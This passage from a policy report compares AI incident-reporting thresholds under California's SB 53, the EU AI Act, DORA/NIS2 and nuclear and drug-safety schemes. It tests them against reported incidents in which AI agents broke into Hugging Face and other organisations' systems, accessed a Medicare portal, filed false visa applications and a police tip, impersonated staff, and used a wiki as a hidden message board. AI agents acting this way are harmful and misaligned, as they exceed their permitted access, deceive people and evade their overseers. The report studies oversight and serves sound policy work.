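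Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". That is only partly true of its reporting threshold. The law requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates every year to the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but doesn't require this for the definition of a critical safety incident.

The Office of Emergency Services can also accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to SB 53's reporting rules, if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chose this route would break state law if it failed to meet the federal standard. This could make voluntary federal guidance on near misses binding, but only for developers that opt in, and few would choose a stricter rule.

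OpenAI has also asked for changes, in a request that Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* dates to 22 August. In passages quoted by Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI proposed a duty to monitor models during training and evaluation for "potential serious incidents". It described these as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger security throughout a model's development.

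These passages contain no proposal to lower the reporting threshold. Under such an amendment, a developer would have to monitor for intrusions like the one at Hugging Face but might not have to report them. Even so, monitoring might have helped OpenAI discover the Medicare access sooner.

Engadget presents the request as a reversal because OpenAI had opposed "the bill" in 2024, when the bill was SB 1047. Diario TI calls the request a change of emphasis, noting that OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom asked for state rules to match federal and international ones and did not name SB 53.

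### What other American laws would catch

Companies also have disclosure duties that are not specific to AI. A September 2026 explainer from CNA, a Singapore broadcaster, describes the main ones. Under rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, a public company that determines a cybersecurity incident is material to investors must disclose it within four business days, describing the incident and its likely effect on the business.

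This rule protects shareholders, so it can miss events that matter to everyone else. It does not cover privately held developers. A public company could also conclude that an agent's intrusion into somebody else's network was immaterial to its own finances, even if the intrusion revealed a lot about its models.

All 50 states have laws that require companies to notify people, and in some cases regulators, when a data breach exposes certain types of personal information. There is no general federal equivalent, though federal statutes cover some companies in industries such as healthcare and finance. The company that suffers the breach is responsible for giving notice. If the dataset rows copied from Hugging Face had contained personal information of a type covered by these laws, Hugging Face would probably have had to notify the people affected, but the laws would not have required OpenAI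 to explain what its agents were doing there.

The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, can pursue a company that misrepresents how safe its products are. This discourages false statements but creates no general duty to report incidents. According to CNA's explainer, a company may have no clear obligation to disclose alarming behaviour in testing if there is no data breach, effect on investors or harm to consumers. Most of the five incidents fit this description.

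### The case for waiting until harm occurs

One advantage of a harm threshold is that death, injury and large losses usually leave evidence outside the developer's control, such as medical records, insurance claims and police files. An authority can use that evidence to check whether the developer should have reported an incident. Another advantage is that a court can impose a fine without first deciding what it means for a model to deceive someone.

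The rule also takes little work to follow and enforce. A developer doesn't need staff to assess every blocked connection, and a small state office can read each report it receives. Few reports will be false alarms, and little confidential information will leave the company. The rule matches the practice Wei and Heim found in older industries.

A threshold based on harm is less clear when someone has to establish what caused the harm. If a patient dies after an AI agent disrupts a hospital's computers, the hospital and the developer could argue for months about whether the disruption caused the death. The 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, so the developer might say that it has not discovered one yet. SB 53's requirement that the model "materially contribute" to a catastrophe could lead to a similar dispute.

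Harm reports are easy to check because the harm is visible, but this also limits how much people can learn from them. Arnold and Llerena argue that if a law covers only massive damage or loss of life, the government and the public will learn little they don't already know. This is slightly overstated, because a developer's report could add missing facts even after a very visible disaster. For example, Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it, and a report from the developer could have identified them. Such a report would still come too late to prevent the disaster.

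The threshold is also poorly suited to the legislature's reasons for requiring reports. According to SB 53's findings, timely reports help the government respond when advanced capabilities emerge that "may pose a threat to the public". It can't do that if it learns of those capabilities only after people have died. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act, made a similar point about national security when he told Mission Local that "you don't wait for an attack and then decide what to do about it".

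The deception clause was the legislature's one attempt to get information earlier, but to apply it, a developer must first judge whether the model's behaviour was deceptive and what it implies about the risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena point out that incident reports are supposed to help produce this information. They would accept a high threshold for burdensome disclosures, but they think a much wider range of events should qualify when a report requires only the few facts that SB 53 asks for.

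The strongest evidence that the threshold misses too much comes from Bonta's lawsuit, though it is still an allegation. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state says OpenAI admitted it had "lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing". This was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly. SB 53's clause on "loss of control" applies only if there is death or bodily injury, so if nobody was hurt, OpenAI might not have had to report any of these events under that clause. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singled it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

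SB 53 gives the state other sources of information besides incident reports. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but these assessments are not accounts of particular events. The law also protects employees who deal with safety incidents if they raise certain serious concerns, but whistleblowing still depends on someone taking a personal risk. California learned the figure of 80 through an investigation that began after the Hugging Face attack.

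A harm threshold is therefore reasonable in a law meant to establish responsibility after a disaster, but it does not provide early warning. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as a way to gather evidence about AI risks for future policy. It concludes that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

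### How the five incidents fare

The table applies SB 53's definition to each incident. Only the Hugging Face result rests on an official's public statement; the other results are analysis. The last column, also analysis, shows what New York's abandoned June 2025 text might have required if it had been in force.

| Incident | Listed harm | Deception of the developer | Report due under SB 53? | Basis | June 2025 New York text |
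|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | None known | Arguable | No | Official testimony | Probably reportable |
| Medicare portal | None known | No published evidence | No | Analysis | Arguable |
| Three organisations | None known | No published evidence | No | Analysis | Probably reportable |
| Visa applications and police tip | None known | No published evidence | No | Analysis | Probably not reportable |
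| Epoch AI website | None known | No published evidence | No | Analysis | Arguable |

Even a lower threshold would not have guaranteed that the victim in the Medicare case heard sooner. A 15-day deadline would have required a report to California by late August, but SB 53 does not expressly allow the state to forward such a report to foreign governments.

Mission Local also concluded that SB 53 did not cover Anthropic's breaches of outside organisations. Mythos 5's malicious software package interfered with other people's computers, but there is no sign of injury or of losses on the scale the law requires.

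The false tip to the police was a deception, but SB 53 covers only deception of the developer. Claude Haiku 4.5 is also a small model. If Anthropic trained it with fewer than the 10²⁶ operations that define a frontier model, the law would encourage a report but not require one, even after a serious injury.

The agents that probed Epoch AI's website impersonated staff, which again is not the kind of deception the law covers. Trajectory Labs would have a duty to report only if it were a frontier developer. Otherwise, the 15-day reporting period would begin only when the company that trained the model discovered what had happened in Trajectory Labs' test.

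## Thresholds based on severity

Under SB 53, severity mostly determines whether a developer has to report an event. It affects the deadline only when danger is imminent, in which case the developer has 24 hours to report. In the European Union, severity determines both whether and how soon a developer must report. The AI Act lists the kinds of harm that make an incident reportable, and a code of practice based on the Act sets a different deadline for each kind.

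### The EU's definition of a serious incident

The reportable event under the AI Act is a "serious incident". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition in Article 3(49), which covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
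- a breach of obligations in EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

These thresholds are much lower than California's. A single death is enough to require a report, even if the developer never lost control of the model. Property damage has to be serious but doesn't have to reach a billion dollars.

As with most of SB 53's list, all four results are harms that have already happened, so the definition measures actual rather than potential severity. It is also vague. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of its terms undefined or loosely described, which has drawn wide criticism from industry. California's billion-dollar threshold is clearer, though very hard to reach.

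The Act imposes two separate reporting duties. Article 73 applies to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Frontier developers fall under Article 55, which applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models so capable that their failures could affect the EU market or society at large. The European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), covers the Article 73 duty and expressly excludes the Article 55 duty.

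### Deadlines by type of harm

Article 55 requires developers to report "without undue delay" but doesn't specify a number of days. The deadlines in days come from the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the final text of the code's Safety and Security chapter.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
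| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The developer needs only a reasonable suspicion, not proof, that the model caused the harm.

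A developer has ten days to report a death but only two to report a power cut, probably because the deadlines depend more on urgency than on severity. A failing power grid can keep hurting people while the authorities wait for a report, and stolen model weights can spread. A regulator would therefore need one list to rank incidents by severity and another to decide which to act on first.

The initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the developer's response. If the developer doesn't yet know something, it can say so. It must then update the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. Within 60 days of resolving it, the developer must file a final version that includes a root cause analysis. If several similar serious incidents happen within the reporting period, the developer may cover them all in the report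 on the first one.

The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are among the companies that signed it, but Meta did not (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). Companies can also show that they comply with the Act by other means (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Meta therefore has the same duty as OpenAI to report serious incidents, but it hasn't committed to the code's deadlines.

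A cybersecurity breach has its own deadline in the code, but it isn't one of the four harms listed in the Act. The code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over its own wording. On a strict reading, then, a breach is reportable only if it also causes one of the four harms, and the five-day deadline applies only to those breaches. On a looser reading, a serious breach is a serious incident in its own right. The difference matters most for stolen weights. Under the looser reading, a developer would have to report the theft within five days even if nobody was hurt, whereas the strict reading would require someone to decide whether the theft was "serious harm to property".

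### Near misses in the code

The code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". A near miss on its own doesn't require a report. But a report on a serious incident must include any patterns the developer found in its monitoring that are plausibly connected to the incident, "such as individual or aggregate data on near misses". The initial report doesn't have to include these patterns, so the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may not see them until weeks or months later.

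A developer that stops 50 intrusions by its own agents, with no serious incident, therefore doesn't have to report any of them. If a later intrusion succeeds and does serious damage, the developer has to describe the relevant earlier attempts. Repetition alone doesn't trigger a report, although EU rules for finance and cybersecurity do take recurring incidents into account.

The code is stronger on finding incidents. Developers that signed it agree to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases for signs of serious incidents involving their models. They also agree to make it easier for users and other outsiders to report problems to the developer or the authorities.

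### What OpenAI told the Commission

On 23 July, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed, without giving details, that OpenAI had notified the EU about the Hugging Face break-in, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. A week later, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them of their incidents before announcing them publicly, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI traced the break-in to its agents on 20 July and announced it the next day. If the officials were right, OpenAI notified them by 21 July, well within the five-day limit, which would have ended on 25 July.

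The Commission could not have punished OpenAI for failing to report at that point. The duty to report had applied since August 2025, but the Commission's power to investigate and impose fines began only on 2 August 2026.

There was also some doubt about whether the Act covered the break-in, because one of the models was an unreleased prototype and both were being tested. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* mentions legal experts who think the Act applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico calls this a broad interpretation that companies might challenge in court. The code partly supports the Commission, because its signatories promised to report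 serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) also concludes that the break-in was reportable, but warns that future incidents may not be.

OpenAI later sent the Commission a report about a German wiki for software developers. Outside researchers had found that thousands of agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems used the site as a message board between 11 May and 2 July. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reported that Regnier confirmed on 7 September that the Commission had received the report but would not say when.

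OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident that came to light around that time, involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this to the news site Euractiv and said the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* presented the lack of a report as a failure to follow EU rules, but noted that the law isn't entirely clear on how serious an event must be before a company has to report it.

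Since then the Commission has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* and on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and how models are monitored after release. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, it asked how many there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed.

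Three days later, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, explained these questions to Portuguese journalists. The companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. She called requests for information the usual first step and said a formal investigation was possible.

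### How the nuclear industry rates events

The nuclear industry rates events by severity, including those that hurt nobody, on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES). The International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the scale in 1990 so that officials could explain the seriousness of an event to the public in consistent terms. Level 0 is for events with no safety significance, Levels 1 to 3 are incidents, and Levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below it. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 is rated Level 5, and Chernobyl and Fukushima are both rated Level 7.

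To assign a level, assessors look at radiation doses and releases outside the plant, damage to the barriers inside it, and "defence in depth", the plant's system of layered safeguards. The event gets the highest level that any of these produces. The first two criteria reflect the event's actual severity, while defence in depth reflects its potential severity, or how close it came to something worse.

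An event that releases no radiation can still be rated Level 3 solely for its effect on defence in depth, the layers of protection against an accident. In October 1989, a turbine fire at the Vandellòs 1 plant in Spain disabled several safety systems. No radioactive material escaped, but the event is rated Level 3 because so few layers of protection remained.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2008 user's manual gives a simple method for rating events at facilities other than operating power reactors, which have a related method. The assessor first works out the highest level the event could have reached if every safeguard had failed, then counts the independent safeguards that were still working (called "safety layers" in the manual) and reads the rating from a table.

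| Safeguards remaining | Worst case at Level 5–7 | Worst case at Level 3–4 | Worst case at Level 1–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than three | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| One or none | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Assessors can add a level if one fault disabled several safeguards, or if the event exposed poor procedures or a weak safety culture. INES is mainly a communication tool, but it also works as an international reporting threshold, because the agency asks governments to notify it of events at Level 2 or above.

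### Counting the safeguards left in two AI incidents

The same table, with illustrative ratings, can give a rough idea of how potential severity might work for AI. The method assumes that safeguards fail independently, which weakens the comparison because a capable agent that defeats one safeguard may be able to defeat the others in the same way.

OpenAI's tests on 5 July, six days before the attack on Hugging Face, are a good example because no harm to outsiders was known yet. Staff had just discovered that someone or something had taken control of an internal software service. Suppose two assessors agree that the worst case, a large attack on outside computer systems, belongs in the column for Levels 5–7.

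Both raters count the remaining safeguards carefully, but only one has the whole file. The other knows only what the people responding to the outage knew. She counts three safeguards: the agents have no internet access, they can't communicate with one another, and a monitoring system alerts staff to odd behaviour. She therefore rates the incident Level 1. Her colleague also knows about the messages and internet access that another team saw in late May, and about the 27 June alert that didn't stop the test. He rules out the first two safeguards, doubts the third, and rates the incident Level 3.

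If the law had required a report within five days for anything rated Level 2 or above, the second assessor's rating would have made a report due by 10 July, the day before the attack began. No report would have been due under the first assessor's rating.

In the Medicare case, two assessors could agree on the number of safeguards and still disagree about the rating. Services Australia's monitoring didn't notice the agent, and OpenAI found the access only weeks later, so the main safeguard left was whatever separated the statistics portal from the systems that hold patients' records. An assessor who regards the portal as a website full of statistics would put the worst case, a leak of internal files, at Level 1–2 and rate the event at Level 1. An assessor who thinks the agent might have gone on to reach medical claims would put the worst case at Level 3–4 and rate the event at Level 2. To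 settle the disagreement, they would need to know how well the two systems were separated, but Services Australia holds that information and the developer would have to rate the event without it.

Another problem arises when the victim catches the intruder, as Hugging Face did. If developers could count their victims' security among the remaining safeguards, an attack on a well-defended company would get a lower rating than the same attack on a poorly defended one. That rating would be a reasonable measure of how close the event came to disaster, but a poor measure of how well the developer controlled its agents, because OpenAI would get credit for Hugging Face's work.

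### When developers grade their own incidents

In each of these examples, the developer would be the first to decide how serious the event was, and it wouldn't have to report an event it rated low. OpenAI filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, and the public can't tell whether it judged the incident too minor, considered its informal contact with the AI Office sufficient, or simply failed to file.

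A law could instead use fixed criteria, listing events that developers must always report, such as an agent's unauthorised entry into another organisation's systems. This would leave less to the developer's judgement. Arnold and Llerena would add events that show unexpected capabilities or a failure of safety measures. They also argue that deception or loss of control should be sufficient, but not necessary, to require a report. Fixed criteria work best when they describe things an outsider can check, such as whether an agent entered a system without permission, rather than "serious harm to property".

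Provisional reports are another option. Japan's nuclear regulator rated Fukushima at Level 4 on 12 March 2011, raised it to Level 5 six days later and to Level 7 on 12 April. The first rating was far too low, but the regulator had already told the world about the accident. The EU's code allows for similar revisions. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that the Commission doesn't regard a report as an admission of wrongdoing, though the article cautions that this may not hold in practice. Provisional reports allow developers to correct a wrong rating, but they don't help if the developer decides at the start that the event falls below the threshold and sends nothing.

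In the nuclear industry, a national authority usually confirms the operator's severity rating. The EU has no equivalent step for AI incidents. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, points out that EU rules don't require an independent investigation even after an incident like the one at Hugging Face. It recommends such investigations for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter to EU leaders that objects to basing the most demanding duties on companies' own declarations and calls for the EU to be able to verify them.

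Under Article 91 the Commission can demand documents from a developer, and under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself if the documents aren't enough. But it has to know what to ask about. A simple improvement would be to make developers log every event they considered and rated below the threshold, with a sentence or two of reasons, and let the AI Office inspect a sample. The log would miss events that nobody at the company noticed, but it would make it riskier to call a serious event minor, and the AI Office would no longer depend on the press to find out about such an event.

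### Verdicts under the EU rules

The table assumes that the developers follow the code and that the Commission official's view of testing is correct. The verdicts are analysis, not official findings.

| Incident | Harm listed in the Act | Report due? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Serious harm to property is arguable; a serious cybersecurity breach under the code | Probably yes | Whether a breach counts without a listed harm |
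| Three organisations | As above | Probably yes, if the breaches affected the EU | Where the organisations and affected systems were |
| Medicare portal | None clear | Probably not | Whether the breach was serious and had any effect in the EU |
| Visa applications and police tip | None known | No | Very little |
| Epoch AI website | None known | No | Very little; the attempts were near misses at most |

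The case for a report is strongest for the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI made one. The break-in was a serious breach on any ordinary reading, and the Commission official cited it as one the Act covers. Anthropic also told the Commission about its three breaches, but it is harder to say whether it met the five-day limit, because the date it first knew its models were involved isn't public.

The Medicare portal is in Australia, and there is no evidence that the agent accessed personal information. If the access did count as a serious breach under the EU rules, OpenAI's report would have been due by 17 August, because its security team had documented the access by 12 August. That is 24 days before its email reached Services Australia. The Commission might then have been able to warn the Australian government. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) lets the Commission share information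 with countries that have signed a confidentiality agreement.

The remaining events caused none of the listed harms, as far as is known. A developer would have to mention the attempts on Epoch AI's website to the AI Office only if it later had a serious incident that seemed connected to them.

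## Thresholds based on recurring patterns

Each of the three attempts on Epoch AI's website was too minor to report on its own under the EU code. Under a pattern threshold, they would count as a group and might be reportable. Anyone writing such a rule has to decide which events are similar enough to count together, how many must occur within what period, and who counts them.

The EU AI Act has no reporting threshold based on recurring incidents. The European Commission's draft guidance notes that the Act requires reports only of serious incidents, so minor ones cannot add up to a reportable one. The Act's closest provision is its definition of a widespread infringement, part of which covers the same unlawful practice by one operator in at least three member states at the same time, but this measures spread across countries rather than repetition over time. EU rules for finance and cybersecurity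 do count repeated events and are useful models.

### Twice in six months

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) adds detail to the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which governs how banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU handle computer failures. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) does the same for NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, and applies to cloud providers, data centres, search engines, social networks and similar services. Under both regulations, recurring incidents that are too small to report individually count as one reportable incident if they pass three tests.

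| Test | DORA | NIS2 regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Number and period | At least two within six months | At least two within six months |
| Similarity | Same apparent root cause | Same apparent root cause |
| Combined effect | Together they meet the test for a major incident | Together they meet the test for financial loss: over €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower |
| Who checks, and how often | The firm, every month | The company, every quarter |

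To count as major under DORA, an incident must affect a critical service and usually must also cross at least two of six thresholds, which include more than two hours of downtime for a critical service and more than €100,000 in costs. Suppose the same software fault takes down a bank's payment system for 75 minutes in January and another 75 minutes in March, and each failure costs €60,000. If neither crosses any other threshold, the bank doesn't have to report the January failure. In March it has to report the two failures as one major incident, because together they caused 150 minutes of downtime and cost €120,000. Microenterprises and some other firms don't have to combine recurring incidents this way.

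The rule exists because repeated failures with the same cause "can indicate significant deficiencies and weaknesses" in how a firm manages risk, according to the DORA regulation's preamble. A second failure suggests that the firm did not fix the fault after the first.

Both rules require incidents to have a serious combined effect, so the number of incidents alone is not enough. This makes the rules a poor fit for near misses. DORA defines an incident as something that has already had an adverse impact on data or services, so 50 blocked intrusions with no impact would not count. The NIS2 regulation is more flexible because it includes losses that an incident "is capable of causing", but it covers only the company's own losses. If a developer's agents damaged an outsider's systems, the damage would count only to the extent that it could cost the developer money. A version for frontier developers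 would need to count harm to outsiders or drop the combined-effect test.

The rules can also be slow. The second event might come almost six months after the first, and the company might not connect the two until its next scheduled check. By then the first event could be nearly seven months old under DORA and nearly nine under the NIS2 regulation.

There is little public evidence on how well the recurrence rule works. The *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) by the European Supervisory Authorities, the three EU agencies that oversee finance, covers DORA's first year. It records 3,383 major incidents but has no separate figure for recurring ones.

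### Which events count as similar

Both EU rules define similarity by the "apparent" root cause, so a company can match two events before it has finished investigating either. But a root cause can be described broadly or narrowly, and both descriptions might be true even though only the broad one produces a pattern. For example, one engineer could say that three blocked intrusions all happened because the model pursued its task beyond its limits. Another could blame a wrong network setting for the first, a badly worded instruction for the second and a fault in the test software for the third.

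Standard categories can be too broad to identify recurring incidents. Financial firms choose from five high-level root causes in their final reports: malicious actions, process failure, system failure, human error and external events. Half of the major incidents in 2025 involved system failure, so a developer using that label would group incidents that had almost nothing in common. Firms also apply the same criteria differently. The European Supervisory Authorities found that one firm's unusual reading of the criteria had raised the incident total for its sector.

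For AI agents, a better definition of similar events would use facts that the developer's logs should already contain: what the agent did, what kind of system it acted on, and which safeguard stopped it or failed. Two events could count as similar if they match on any two of these, even if people disagree about why they happened. The Medicare access and the attempt on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare a day later would match, since in both cases agents tried to get into a government source of health data.

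A definition must also specify when several actions count as one event. DORA treats "a series of linked events" as a single incident. Under that rule, the 20 visa applications that Anthropic's agents submitted might be one incident and therefore not a pattern. If each application counts separately, the agents met the EU's minimum of two when they submitted the second.

The number of events that should trigger a report depends on how much a developer uses its models. Suppose one run in 500 million leads to a certain kind of blocked intrusion. A developer with 2 billion runs in six months would expect four such events and have about a 91% chance of seeing at least two. One with 50 million runs would expect 0.1 and have about a 0.5% chance of seeing at least two. With a threshold of two, the larger developer would report nearly every time even though its models were no worse. A rule could use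 a rate instead, such as events per million runs, but developers would then have to disclose how many runs they do. An absolute count also has merit, because four intrusions threaten more outsiders than one does.

### How drug regulators look for patterns

In drug safety, doctors, patients and manufacturers send individual reports of suspected side effects to the authority, whose analysts search the whole collection for combinations of drug and reaction that appear more often than expected. This is called signal detection. One common tool is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which compares a reaction's share of the reports about one drug with its share of the reports about all other drugs. The figures below are invented.

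| Reports about | Liver injury | Other reactions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | a = 12 | b = 188 | 200 |
| All other drugs | c = 200 | d = 9,800 | 10,000 |

The formula is:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)]

Liver injury makes up 12 of the drug's 200 reports, or 6%, but only 2% of the reports about other drugs, so the PRR is 3. Analysts often treat a combination of drug and reaction as a signal if there are at least three cases, the PRR is at least 2, and the chi-squared statistic is at least 4. That statistic measures how far the numbers depart from what chance would produce. Here it is about 15, so the drug meets all three criteria. A signal is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the drug causes liver injury, because the patients may have been taking it for an illness that itself damages the liver.

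An AI authority could do the same with models in place of drugs and types of agent behaviour in place of reactions. It would need individual reports, including those of minor events, because the calculation uses all four cells of the table. If developers reported only after they had found a pattern themselves, the authority would have no ordinary reports to compare it with. Signal detection therefore relies on reports collected under a lower threshold, such as a near-miss threshold or a voluntary scheme, and can't replace that threshold.

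A developer could also exploit the ratio, because it measures shares of reports, not how often something happens per user or per run. If the drug's manufacturer sent in 400 more reports of mild nausea, liver injury would fall to 12 reports out of 600, or 2%, and the PRR would drop to 1. The signal would vanish even though the same 12 people had been hurt. A developer that reported every trivial event could hide a serious pattern in the same way, even without meaning to.

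### Five developers and one pool

When each developer counts only its own events, nobody can see a pattern spread across several companies. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose there are five developers, and each expects 0.3 events of a certain kind in six months. Assume also that the events are random and independent, so that one doesn't make another more likely. The number of events then follows a Poisson distribution, and for an expected number λ the probability of two or more is:

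P = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ)

For one developer, λ is 0.3 and the probability of two or more events is about 4%. The probability that at least one of the five developers sees two or more is about 17%. For a body that pools all the reports, λ is 1.5 and the probability of seeing two or more is about 44%. So in about 27% of six-month periods, the industry has at least two events, but no developer has more than one and nobody reports anything.

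Under these assumptions the events are unrelated, so those patterns are all coincidences and not a strong argument for pooling. A pooled body needs a higher threshold than a single developer. If it waited for three events, chance alone would produce a pattern about 19% of the time, close to the 17% for separate counting. The second row below shows the effect of a fault shared by all five developers that triples the expected number of events for each, from 0.3 to 0.9.

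| Expected events per developer | One given developer sees two | At least one of five sees two | Pool sees two | Pool sees three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (chance alone) | 4% | 17% | 44% | 19% |
| 0.9 (shared fault) | 23% | 72% | 94% | 83% |

With about the same rate of false alarms, the pool with a three-event threshold detects the shared fault 83% of the time, compared with 72% for developers counting alone. This gain is modest, and the larger benefit is that the pooled body can see which companies the events came from. A developer that sees only its own two events can't tell whether the fault lies in its model or in something the whole industry uses.

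Real events are often not independent. Many small banks rely on the same suppliers, and the European Supervisory Authorities found that a single failure can generate dozens of related major incidents. The same could happen if several developers used one testing firm and its software had a fault. A pooled count would rise quickly, though there would be only one problem to fix. The problem would still be worth knowing about, but the number of reports would exaggerate it.

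Duplicate reports are another complication. In a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife that Wei and Heim cite, reports from air traffic staff made up 7% of the US aviation regulator's database and added information to another 7% of reports, which other sources had already submitted. Such duplicates help investigators but can inflate a count. If OpenAI and Hugging Face both reported the July break-in, a body that pooled reports carelessly would record two intrusions. Several industry bodies could pool reports, but any that did would need enough detail to recognise when two reports describe the same event.

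### What counting misses

Under a pattern threshold, the first event always goes unreported. This is acceptable if the event was harmless and nobody else was exposed, but an outsider whose system was entered by an agent has as much reason to want a warning after one entry as after three. If the threshold is two events within six months, a developer with one event every seven months would also never reach it.

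The rule also gives developers a reason to label similar events differently. After the first event, a manager knows that a second one with the same label will require a report. The manager can avoid the report without lying, because most events have several causes and it is easy to emphasise a different one. An authority could limit this by fixing the categories in advance and checking a sample of the logs, including events that the developer decided were unrelated.

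Some engineers may avoid recording events at all. Slides from a USENIX (2025) conference quote an engineering lead at a financial technology firm as saying that DORA had made the process so complicated that "developers are now scared to raise incidents". This is one person's account, and it concerns DORA as a whole rather than its recurrence rule. But unrecorded events would be especially bad for a pattern threshold, because each one lowers the count.

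A single extreme event forms no pattern, so DORA uses recurrence only to supplement its other thresholds. A successful, malicious and unauthorised intrusion into a critical service must be reported the first time it happens if it may lead to data loss, even if it crosses none of the other thresholds. An AI law would need a similar exception, but it should not depend on malice. Nobody at OpenAI meant its agents to attack Hugging Face, and a developer could argue that an agent acting without instructions had no malicious purpose.

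### Fewer reports, more meaning

The main argument for a pattern threshold is that most minor events are not worth an official's time. A developer that blocks 40 similar connections in six months would file 40 reports under a near-miss threshold but might file one under a pattern threshold. Under DORA, firms must provide information on recurring incidents "in an aggregated form", according to the reporting rule reproduced in Springflod's *Article 3 Recurring ICT-related incidents* (2025). The single report can also be more useful than the 40, because the developer has to work out what the events have in common before filing it.

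Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, warn that broad or ambiguous duties can discourage participation or swamp a reporting system with poor data. They also note that American regulators have little capacity to spare. The US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million for 2024, while Amazon alone invested $4 billion in Anthropic. Instead of a pattern threshold, they would start with mandatory reports for narrowly defined, severe events and voluntary reports for lesser ones. A pattern threshold could fit between the two by requiring reports of lesser events once they recur.

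A threshold based on recurring patterns saves less work than it appears to, because the developer still has to record and compare every minor event. Most of the work moves from the authority to the developer. This may be worthwhile for a small state office, but it lets the company with the most to lose from finding a pattern decide which events are similar.

### Anthropic's four types of event

Anthropic's October report partly resembles pattern reporting because it sorted lesser events into four types, which let readers see that improper form submissions were a recurring problem.

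The report was closer to a periodic summary, though, because no count triggered it. Anthropic chose the types, the events and the publication date, and did not have to publish when a type reached two or three examples. A regulator could still learn from the report, because categories based on what the model did are easier to check than categories based on causes. If all developers used the same categories and gave dates and totals for each, a regulator could start to compare companies.

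### How the five incidents would fare

The table uses the EU's minimum of two events in six months. One verdict applies if a similar cause is enough to require a report, and the other applies if the events' combined effect must also be serious, as under the EU rules. All the verdicts are this report's own analysis.

| Incident | Two or more events? | Similar cause? | Due on count and cause alone? | Due if the combined effect must be serious? |
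|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, with the earlier warning signs | Yes | Arguable | Probably, before the attack | Not before the attack |
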